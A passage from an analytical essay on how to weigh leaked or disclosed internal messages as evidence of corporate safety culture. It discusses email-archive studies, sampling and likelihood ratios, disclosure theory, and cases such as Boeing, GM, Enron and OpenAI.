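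Indicators from the same source tended to agree, even when they were meant to measure different dimensions. Reader and Gillespie think this happened because each source reflects different people, such as executives on earnings calls and employees in reviews. If they are right, ten measures taken from a company's emails may agree because they describe the same group of writers, which makes their agreement weaker corroboration than it seems. Emails and annual reports can also disagree without either being wrong, because managers and staff can experience the same company differently.

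### Ten million emails at one company

*Enculturation Trajectories* (Srivastava, Goldberg and colleagues, 2018), the most detailed email study in the review, examines how new employees adapt to a company's culture. A mid-sized American technology firm gave the researchers the emails its full-time staff had exchanged between 2009 and 2014. After some exclusions, they had 10,236,668 messages from 601 people.

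They measured how closely each person's style matched that of his or her correspondents, in four steps.

1. A computer sorted the words in each email using a standard dictionary with 64 categories, such as swear words, negations and the pronoun "I". The researchers chose these categories because they capture style better than subject matter. Two people who discuss the same customer complaint will use the same technical terms, but only one of them may swear.
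2. For each month, they calculated what share of a person's categorized words fell into each category, once for the emails the person sent (call this distribution O) and once for those received (I).
3. They measured the distance between the two distributions. If M is the average of O and I, the distance is ½KL(O‖M) + ½KL(I‖M). KL(O‖M) means multiplying each share in O by the base-2 logarithm of that share divided by the matching share in M, then adding up the results. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.
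4. They took the negative logarithm of the distance, so that a higher score means a closer match, and called this cultural fit.

Suppose there were only two categories, swear words and everything else. If swear words made up a tenth of what someone sent and none of what they received, the distance would be about 0.05. It would be the same for someone who never swore but whose colleagues used swear words for a tenth of what they wrote. The score measures only how much a person writes like the people around them, not whether their language is good or bad.

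The scores helped predict who would be promoted and who would be forced out. In the researchers' statistical model, an ordinary employee with high fit had a 48 percent chance of becoming a manager by the end of the third year, compared with about 32 percent at median fit and 18 percent at low fit. An employee with low fit had a 46 percent chance of being forced out within three years, four times the figure at median fit. People who later resigned adapted as quickly as those who stayed, then began to drift away from their colleagues' style about halfway through their time at the firm.

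The evidence for these predictions comes from one company, and the main analysis of departures included only 68 people whom it had pushed out. Style may also be a symptom of something else. An employee who expects dismissal might stop imitating colleagues, or whatever makes someone good at the job might also make them good at picking up office habits. Srivastava and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by comparing each person with their own earlier scores, but accept that they can't rule it out.

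The researchers found that swear words contributed most to the differences in fit, followed by words about religion and family. At this firm, swearing was a sensitive sign of how well someone matched a particular set of correspondents. A profane chat at another company may similarly be better evidence of how two people usually write to each other than of the subject they are discussing. A reader can check this by looking at their messages on harmless subjects.

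The study shows that a whole archive can reveal things about culture that no selection of quotations could, such as the slow drift of employees who later left. This does not establish whether the firm's culture was good, because fit can be equally high among people who ignore warnings and people who act on them. An engineer who kept raising an unwelcome concern could also have high fit if he did so in the same style as his colleagues.

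The archive was also incomplete because the researchers excluded emails to and from outsiders and all messages exchanged with the company's attorneys. Such messages would have mattered a great deal in the safety cases, where they include Forkner's emails to airlines and any legal advice about a defect.

### What the Enron archive offers

Outsiders can't check that study against the messages, because Srivastava and colleagues deleted the text after scoring it. To illustrate the scoring in print, they used an email by Kenneth Lay, the chairman of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting scandal. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission published a large collection of Enron's emails in 2003, during an investigation into the manipulation of energy markets in the western United States.

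The version of the Enron email archive that most researchers use contains about half a million messages from about 150 people, most of them senior managers. Anyone can use it to check a quotation against the rest of the thread, count how often an expression occurred before the scandal, or map who wrote to whom, none of which is possible with the exhibits from an ordinary trial. Brandy Aven mapped who wrote to whom in a 2015 study of crime at Enron.

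The Enron collection covers less than 1 percent of the company's around 20,000 employees, and it exists because a regulator was investigating energy trading. It has no attachments, which is how staff often send test reports, charts and meeting notes. Some of the best evidence at Boeing and Thiokol was in documents of these kinds. The people who prepared the Enron collection also deleted some messages at the request of affected employees. This was reasonable, because the emails contained private matters unrelated to the investigation, but it probably removed more informal talk than business correspondence, and informal talk is what a student of culture most wants to see. No matching collection exists from an honest competitor, so it is hard to tell which habits were peculiar to Enron.

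### Having software read for warnings

For safety, it would be more useful to measure what happens after someone raises a concern than to count swear words, which doesn't identify warnings. In *Safety listening in organizations*, Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025) reviewed research on this and found 36 terms and definitions. Most described listeners' motives, and Pandolfo and colleagues attribute this to researchers' reliance on surveys and interviews. They propose defining safety listening as behaviour, meaning how people respond when someone calls for action to prevent harm.

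An archive is well suited to this definition. A researcher could find every message that warns of a hazard, then record whether and how quickly anyone replied, and whether a test or repair followed. The researcher could then calculate, for example, the share of warnings that led to action within a month. No one could calculate such a rate from the two OpenAI emails or Boisjoly's memo.

Reading a whole archive used to take too much labour. At one minute per message, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 83 years to read the ten million emails in the technology firm's archive. A large language model can read them all, following written instructions about what counts as a warning. Unlike a word count, it can also take account of the surrounding sentences. The usual check is to have two people independently label a random sample and then compare the model's labels with theirs.

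High agreement can be misleading when warnings are rare. If one message in a thousand is a warning, a program that never finds any will agree with a perfect human coder 99.9 percent of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which would be zero for that program. Kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

False alarms are the other problem. If a model catches 90 percent of warnings and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else, then in a million emails with 1,000 warnings it would find 900 of them and add 9,990 false alarms. Only about 8 percent of the flagged messages would be genuine warnings. People could read all 10,890 flagged messages, so the model would still save a great deal of work, but the raw count would overstate the number of warnings about elevenfold. Someone would also have to read a sample of the unflagged messages to estimate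 how many warnings the model had missed.

Human coders are also an imperfect standard. In the study by Reader and colleagues, two psychologists judged whether each indicator measured shared values. They agreed on 87 percent of the indicators, and a third psychologist settled the rest. Human coders are even less reliable as a standard for sarcasm. If a model and two coders all label a message serious, all three may have misread it in the way Kruger and colleagues found that students did. To test whether a model identifies tone correctly, a researcher would need to compare its labels with what the senders said they meant, preferably when asked soon after writing.

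### Consent, monitoring and unwritten talk

Reader and colleagues found that researchers using unobtrusive data rarely obtained consent, mostly because the data were public. Employees' emails are not public, and each message involves at least two people. Asking everyone for consent would be fairer but could leave many gaps in an archive. Pollmann and Roos got ratings from the senders of only 61 of their 361 emails, or 17 percent. Some of the other senders may have been too busy to answer a survey, but the emails that remained were rated more pleasant, which suggests that missing consent would distort an archive as well as shrink it.

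In the technology firm's study, the researchers protected people differently, by keeping the data on secure servers at the firm and removing both the text and identifying details once they had scored the text. Removing them makes a leak less harmful, but it also means nobody can go back to the emails with a new question, such as how the staff responded to warnings.

Unobtrusive measures stop working once the people being measured adjust to them. Reader and colleagues suggest that regulators could use such indicators to identify organizations of concern. A company that knew this would have a reason to improve its wording, which is cheaper than improving its tests. General Motors had already trained engineers to avoid certain words, even without this incentive. Employees would also have reasons to be cautious. An employer could use a score that falls before people resign to decide whom to pass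 over for promotion, and employees who learned of the score might start to imitate their colleagues on purpose.

Some of the most important exchanges leave no text to score. Thiokol's managers changed their advice on the Challenger launch during a half-hour discussion in person in Utah. If a department starts giving its warnings by phone, a program that counts written warnings may rate the department as safer than before. Srivastava and colleagues' scoring method would also work on transcripts of phone calls, but few offices record their calls, and people who knew they were being recorded could discuss difficult subjects elsewhere.

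## Selection, context and performance compared across the cases

The table below compares eight cases. The "first reading" is the interpretation that lawyers, politicians or reporters gave the records when they became public.

| Case | Who chose the records | Size of the pool, and what became famous | Did the authors answer questions? | Best check on the first reading | Did it survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
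| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing, House majority staff, reporters | About 600,000 pages; a few chat lines | Forkner did not testify | Southwest contract, staff survey, technical emails | Pressure over training, yes; a confession of lying, no |
| Ford Pinto | Plaintiffs' lawyers, Mother Jones | Unknown; one memo | Unknown | The memo's own table | No, though other evidence supported the verdict |
| Challenger | Presidential Commission, later Vaughan | Over 122,000 NASA pages; one memo, one remark | Yes, within weeks | Testimony, flight data, earlier risk assessments | Pressure, largely; knowing misconduct, doubtful |
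| GM ignition switch | GM's outside lawyers, NHTSA | Over 41 million documents; one list of words | Over 230 people, in private | Switches taken apart | Neglect, yes; cover-up, unproved |
| Grenfell Tower | Public inquiry | Several companies' files; a few dozen messages | Many, in public; Arconic's Wehrle refused | Fire tests, slides, a head camera | Dishonest marketing, yes |
| Musk v. OpenAI | Musk's lawyers, then OpenAI | Thousands of pages; one diary | Yes | Neighbouring lines in the diary | Weakened; the verdict turned on dates |
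| New Mexico v. Meta | State lawyers, Reuters | Unknown; one rulebook, a few messages | Unknown | Meta confirmed and deleted the rules | Rulebook, yes; messages, disputed |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Employees, The New York Times | Unknown; two employees' emails | Not yet | OpenAI learned of the attack from its victim | Untested in court |

Initial interpretations were most reliable where someone could compare the words with a test or a physical object, as with GM's switches and the Grenfell manufacturers' fire tests. Questioning the writers helped less than one might expect. Brockman explained his diary on the witness stand, but the lines next to the famous line were better evidence than his explanation.

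The table has its own selection effect, because these cases became known through a disaster, a lawsuit or a leak. It leaves out companies whose staff wrote the same jokes but never had an accident, so nobody can use it to estimate how often such jokes are followed by a disaster.

### What a search of a million messages can show

Suppose two firms each have an archive of a million messages. Staff at the careful firm write one message contemptuous of safety in every 100,000, and staff at the careless firm write five. On average, the careful firm's archive will contain 10 such messages and the careless firm's 50. The chance that the careful firm has none is about 1 in 22,000.

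If r is the rate of contemptuous messages, the chance of finding at least one in n messages is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. Each likelihood ratio below is the careless firm's chance divided by the careful firm's.

| What the reader sees | Careful firm | Careless firm | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message, found by searching the whole archive | over 99.99% | almost 100% | 1.0 |
| At least one in a random sample of 20,000 | 18% | 63% | 3.5 |
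| Exactly two in a random sample of 20,000 | 1.6% | 18% | 11 |
| None in a random sample of 20,000 | 82% | 37% | 0.45 |
| Twenty messages, found by searching the whole archive | 0.35% | almost 100% | 290 |

A reader who starts with a 50 percent belief that the firm is careless should raise it to about 78 percent if the random sample contains at least one contemptuous message. The reader should stay at 50 percent if a searcher found the message, even if the wording is identical. These figures also assume that the reader recognizes contempt correctly, which strangers often fail to do with typed messages.

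The ratio of 290 that makes twenty messages seem like very strong evidence depends on two assumptions that often fail. The first is that the messages are independent. If two friends wrote all twenty, the searcher has learned a lot about two people and much less about the firm. Boeing made roughly this point when it attributed its messages to a small number of employees. The second is that the reader knows the size of the archive. A large company can look worse than a small one simply because it has more messages to search. If the careful firm had ten million messages, about 100 would be contemptuous, twice as many as at a careless firm with one million.

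The Boeing release of January 2020 ran to 117 pages, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure estimated that it received 600,000 pages in all, or about 5,100 for each page released. This ratio shows how much material there was to choose from, but not how often Boeing's staff wrote contemptuous things. The 600,000 pages came from the FAA, airlines and others as well as from Boeing, in response to requests about the 737 MAX, so they weren't a sample of ordinary correspondence. The 117 pages also included sober documents, such as the Speed Trim email.

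Lawsuits can narrow the record even more. In a letter to the federal committee that was reconsidering the rules on preserving evidence, Microsoft (2011) described its average case as follows:

- preserved: 48,431,250 pages
- collected and processed: 12,915,000
- reviewed by lawyers: 645,750
- produced to the other side: 141,450
- used as evidence: 142

Most of these figures were calculated rather than counted. The first four equal the volume of data multiplied by 61,500 pages per gigabyte. The last relies on a finding in Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Litigation Cost Survey of Major Companies* (2010) that about one produced page in a thousand becomes evidence. The survey reported averages of 4,980,441 pages produced and 4,772 exhibit pages in major cases that went to trial in 2008. Fewer than a fifth of the 200 companies approached answered any of it, and both Microsoft and the survey's sponsors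 wanted narrower duties to preserve or produce documents. The order of magnitude is plausible, but Microsoft's last figure doesn't independently confirm the survey's.

The amount of material cut matters less than the reason for cutting it. Microsoft required an average of 45 employees to preserve their records but collected data from only 12, then removed duplicates and filtered by date and search term. Removing duplicates should leave the proportion of contemptuous messages roughly unchanged, because it has little to do with a message's tone. Search terms are less neutral, and a lawyer who picks 142 pages to win a case is selecting for content. The lawyer still has plenty of messages to choose from at that stage. If the imaginary careful firm produced 141,450 randomly chosen messages, there would be a 76 percent chance that at least one was contemptuous. The chance at the careless firm would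 be nearly 100 percent, only about 1.3 times as high.

### When one document is enough

Judging whether a firm is habitually contemptuous requires knowing how often its staff write contemptuous messages. But a single genuine and clear record can settle whether a manager knew by March that a seal had failed, even if a lawyer read a million pages to find it.

The record has to be clear, because a long search also turns up innocent messages that are worded like admissions. If one innocent message in 500,000 reads that way, an archive of a million will contain about two. Forkner's line about lying to regulators is probably one such message.

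Some documents matter as evidence because they record a decision. A reader can conclude from Ford's April 1971 report that executives postponed safety equipment on that occasion, without knowing how often they did so.

Other documents show that a named manager knew something, as Roper's slides did for his manager at Celotex. An email in a manager's inbox is weaker evidence of knowledge, since it proves only that someone sent it. A reply, such as the OpenAI executives' answer to the two employees, is much stronger evidence.

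A document that shows how someone answered a warning comes closest to evidence of safety culture, but selection can still make it misleading. Suppose managers at the careless firm brush aside 60 percent of written warnings and managers at the careful firm 10 percent. If a reader picks one warning at random and finds that managers brushed it aside, the likelihood ratio is 6. If each firm received a hundred warnings and a searcher looked for a bad answer, the searcher would almost certainly find one at either firm, and the ratio would fall to about 1. The bad answer would still be excellent evidence about the particular hazard and the people who dealt with it, but not about how the firm usually treated warnings.

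Repetition helps show an organization's habits if the documents concern the same warning over time. The six Boeing documents that mention the ten-second reaction time are better evidence than six unrelated complaints would be, because they show how several people treated one hazard over about three years.

### What withheld records suggest

People often assume that a company that withholds its emails must have something to hide, and economists have worked out when this inference is sound. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) analyses a "persuasion game", in which an interested party chooses what to show a decision-maker. The main example is a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and earns more if the customer buys more. He can report or conceal any of the data but can't misreport it.

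The result is that the salesman conceals nothing relevant. Suppose each valve maker has a leak-test score from 1 to 10, all equally likely, and can publish it or keep quiet. If all of them kept quiet, buyers would assume the average, 5.5, so firms with a 6 or better would gain by publishing. Buyers would then assume that a silent firm had a 3, the average of the scores from 1 to 5, so firms with a 4 or 5 would publish too. This continues until only firms with a 1 are silent, and buyers are right to assume that a silent firm has the lowest score.

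For the argument to hold, Milgrom requires that disclosure cost nothing and that the decision-maker be able to detect any withholding. In effect, the buyer must be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which Milgrom acknowledged was an extreme assumption. Teaching slides from Duke University (2025) make a related condition explicit: the holder must always have the information, and the market must know that the holder has it.

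Archives of internal messages usually fail these tests. Disclosure can harm OpenAI if an email describes a security hole that is still open, and it can harm any company if handing over one privileged document leads to demands for others. Outsiders often can't tell whether a record exists. Nobody knows what Google's deleted chats contained, and GM's committees may have had no minutes to withhold. A company may not know what its own archive contains, since lawyers read only a small part of it.

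The conditions are closer to being met when a company must have a particular document and could easily copy it. Arconic had the result of its failed cassette test and could have sent it to any customer who asked. A customer who asked for that result and received only the one for the riveted panel would have had good reason to suspect the worst. METR's table of the evidence it couldn't discuss meets one condition, since readers can see that something is missing, but disclosing that evidence would still have had a downside for Anthropic.

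Experiments suggest that people are not suspicious enough when others withhold information. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), participants who could choose whether to disclose information to others disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was unfavourable. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Most readers of disclosed emails never get such feedback, because they rarely learn what a company held back.

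The best performers can also stay silent. The CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) describes research in which top business schools were the least likely to publicize their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. Restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings did not display them. A company with an excellent safety record might see no need to publish its files, although this explanation becomes less believable once someone has accused it of negligence.

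Milgrom mentions courtroom battles as another use for his model, and one version fits them well. In that version, the salesman has more than k pieces of data, but the buyer can take in only k. The salesman shows the k most favourable, and the buyer assumes that none of the rest is more favourable than the weakest one shown. For a lawyer suing a company, the most favourable documents are the ones most damaging to the company. If the lawyer shows a jury ten messages, the jurors should pay close attention to the mildest, because they can assume that no unseen message is more damaging than that one.

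That ceiling applies only to documents the lawyer had and could use, so it doesn't cover deleted records, privileged records, or documents a judge excluded, such as the Pinto memo. Newspaper readers can apply the same reasoning to an article based on a large leak, but not to one based on two emails from a source who had nothing else.

Courts in Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, sometimes draw conclusions from what board records leave out. According to Young Conaway (2020), the court in *Hughes v. Hu* held that missing minutes supported a reasonable inference about a board's oversight. Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, let stockholders sue Boeing's directors partly because of similar omissions. No board committee was specifically assigned to oversee aircraft safety. From the 737 MAX's development until its grounding in 2019, the Audit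 Committee never mentioned "safety" in relation to it.

This silence is more informative than a gap in a company's chats, because board papers are a small set and a committee that seriously examined the safety of a new aircraft would very probably have left some trace in them. But Zurn took her facts from the stockholders' complaint and the documents attached to it, as judges do when deciding whether a case may go ahead. In the *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, the directors objected that she had only a "partial record". The parties settled, so no trial tested either side's account. The court approved the settlement in March 2022, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court of Chancery Reaffirms Bar Against Discovery to Plead Demand Futility*.

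### Which way the writing leans

The direction in which performative writing distorts a record depends on the audience the writer had in mind.

Banter between friends tends to overstate contempt. A reader should discount the attitude in it more than the facts, since people often joke about things that are true. Chalmers, for instance, was right about Kingspan's Class 0 tests. The Boeing pilot's joke about clowns contains no checkable fact, so it provides very little evidence once its attitude is discounted.

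Memos that people write to protect themselves tend to overstate concern. Suppose an engineer at the valve maker copies ten people into an email saying that he has "serious reservations" about the seal, but makes no specific request and never raises the matter again. He may have been less worried than he sounds. Boisjoly, by contrast, made a specific request and kept pursuing it. Whatever the engineer's motive, his email is still good evidence that ten people received a warning.

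When employees are coached on how to write, as they were in GM's 2008 training, their writing hides both contempt and concern, so a reader has to rely on the measurements, dates and names that remain.

Court decisions can encourage coaching even when judges want better oversight. After Zurn's ruling, the law firm Weil Gotshal (2021) advised directors to document their safety oversight in a form the company can produce to stockholders who demand its records. The advice is sensible and may lead some boards to discuss safety more. But once every board's lawyers insist on a paragraph about safety, careful and careless boards will both have one. The likelihood ratio for finding the paragraph will then approach 1, and its absence will become stronger evidence of carelessness.

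*Chancery Court Bars Discovery to Support Demand Futility* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) reports that recent amendments to Delaware law limit stockholders' demands for company records mainly to formal documents, and generally exclude emails and texts. Stockholders deciding whether to sue will therefore mostly see documents that the company wrote expecting someone to inspect them.

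Selection often adds to the distortion that performance causes. A company's opponents look for banter, which overstates contempt, while the company prefers to show its formal memos, which may overstate concern. Both sides may leave out the ordinary messages in between, so reading one selection from each doesn't produce a balanced sample. Partisan selections are more useful when they overlap, as the two sides' extracts from Brockman's diary did.

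### Questions for weighing a disclosed message

The first two questions decide how much the rest can achieve, so a reader should answer them before studying the words.

1. **Does the message support a claim about one event or about a habit?** For an event, a single clear record may be enough. For a habit, the reader needs a count, a sample or a long sequence.
2. **Who chose it, from how many, and why?** It helps to ask what the same person would have done with a message that pointed the other way. Musk's lawyers had no reason to publish one.
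3. **Does the quotation match the original, and what comes before and after it?** Outside court, where the rule of completeness doesn't apply, readers have to look for the missing text themselves.
4. **For whom did the author write it, for what purpose, and about which product?** Ford's rollover memo fails as evidence about the Pinto's rear-end fires on all three counts.
5. **What did the important words mean in that trade?** The technical meaning made "waiver" less alarming at NASA and "catastrophic" more alarming at Boeing.
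6. **Which way would the audience have pushed the author?** A joke, a memo for the file and a coached report need different corrections.
7. **What did the recipients do next?** A reply, a test, a repair or a delay is usually better evidence than the tone of the message.
8. **Does the corroboration come from a source with different faults?** A second document adds little if it traces back to the same person, as several accusations against Altman traced back to Murati.
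9. **How often would a careful organization in the same business produce a message like this?** None of the eight cases came with a comparable archive from a careful competitor, so any answer is partly a guess. If doubling or halving the guess would change the conclusion about the company's culture, the message is too weak to support it.
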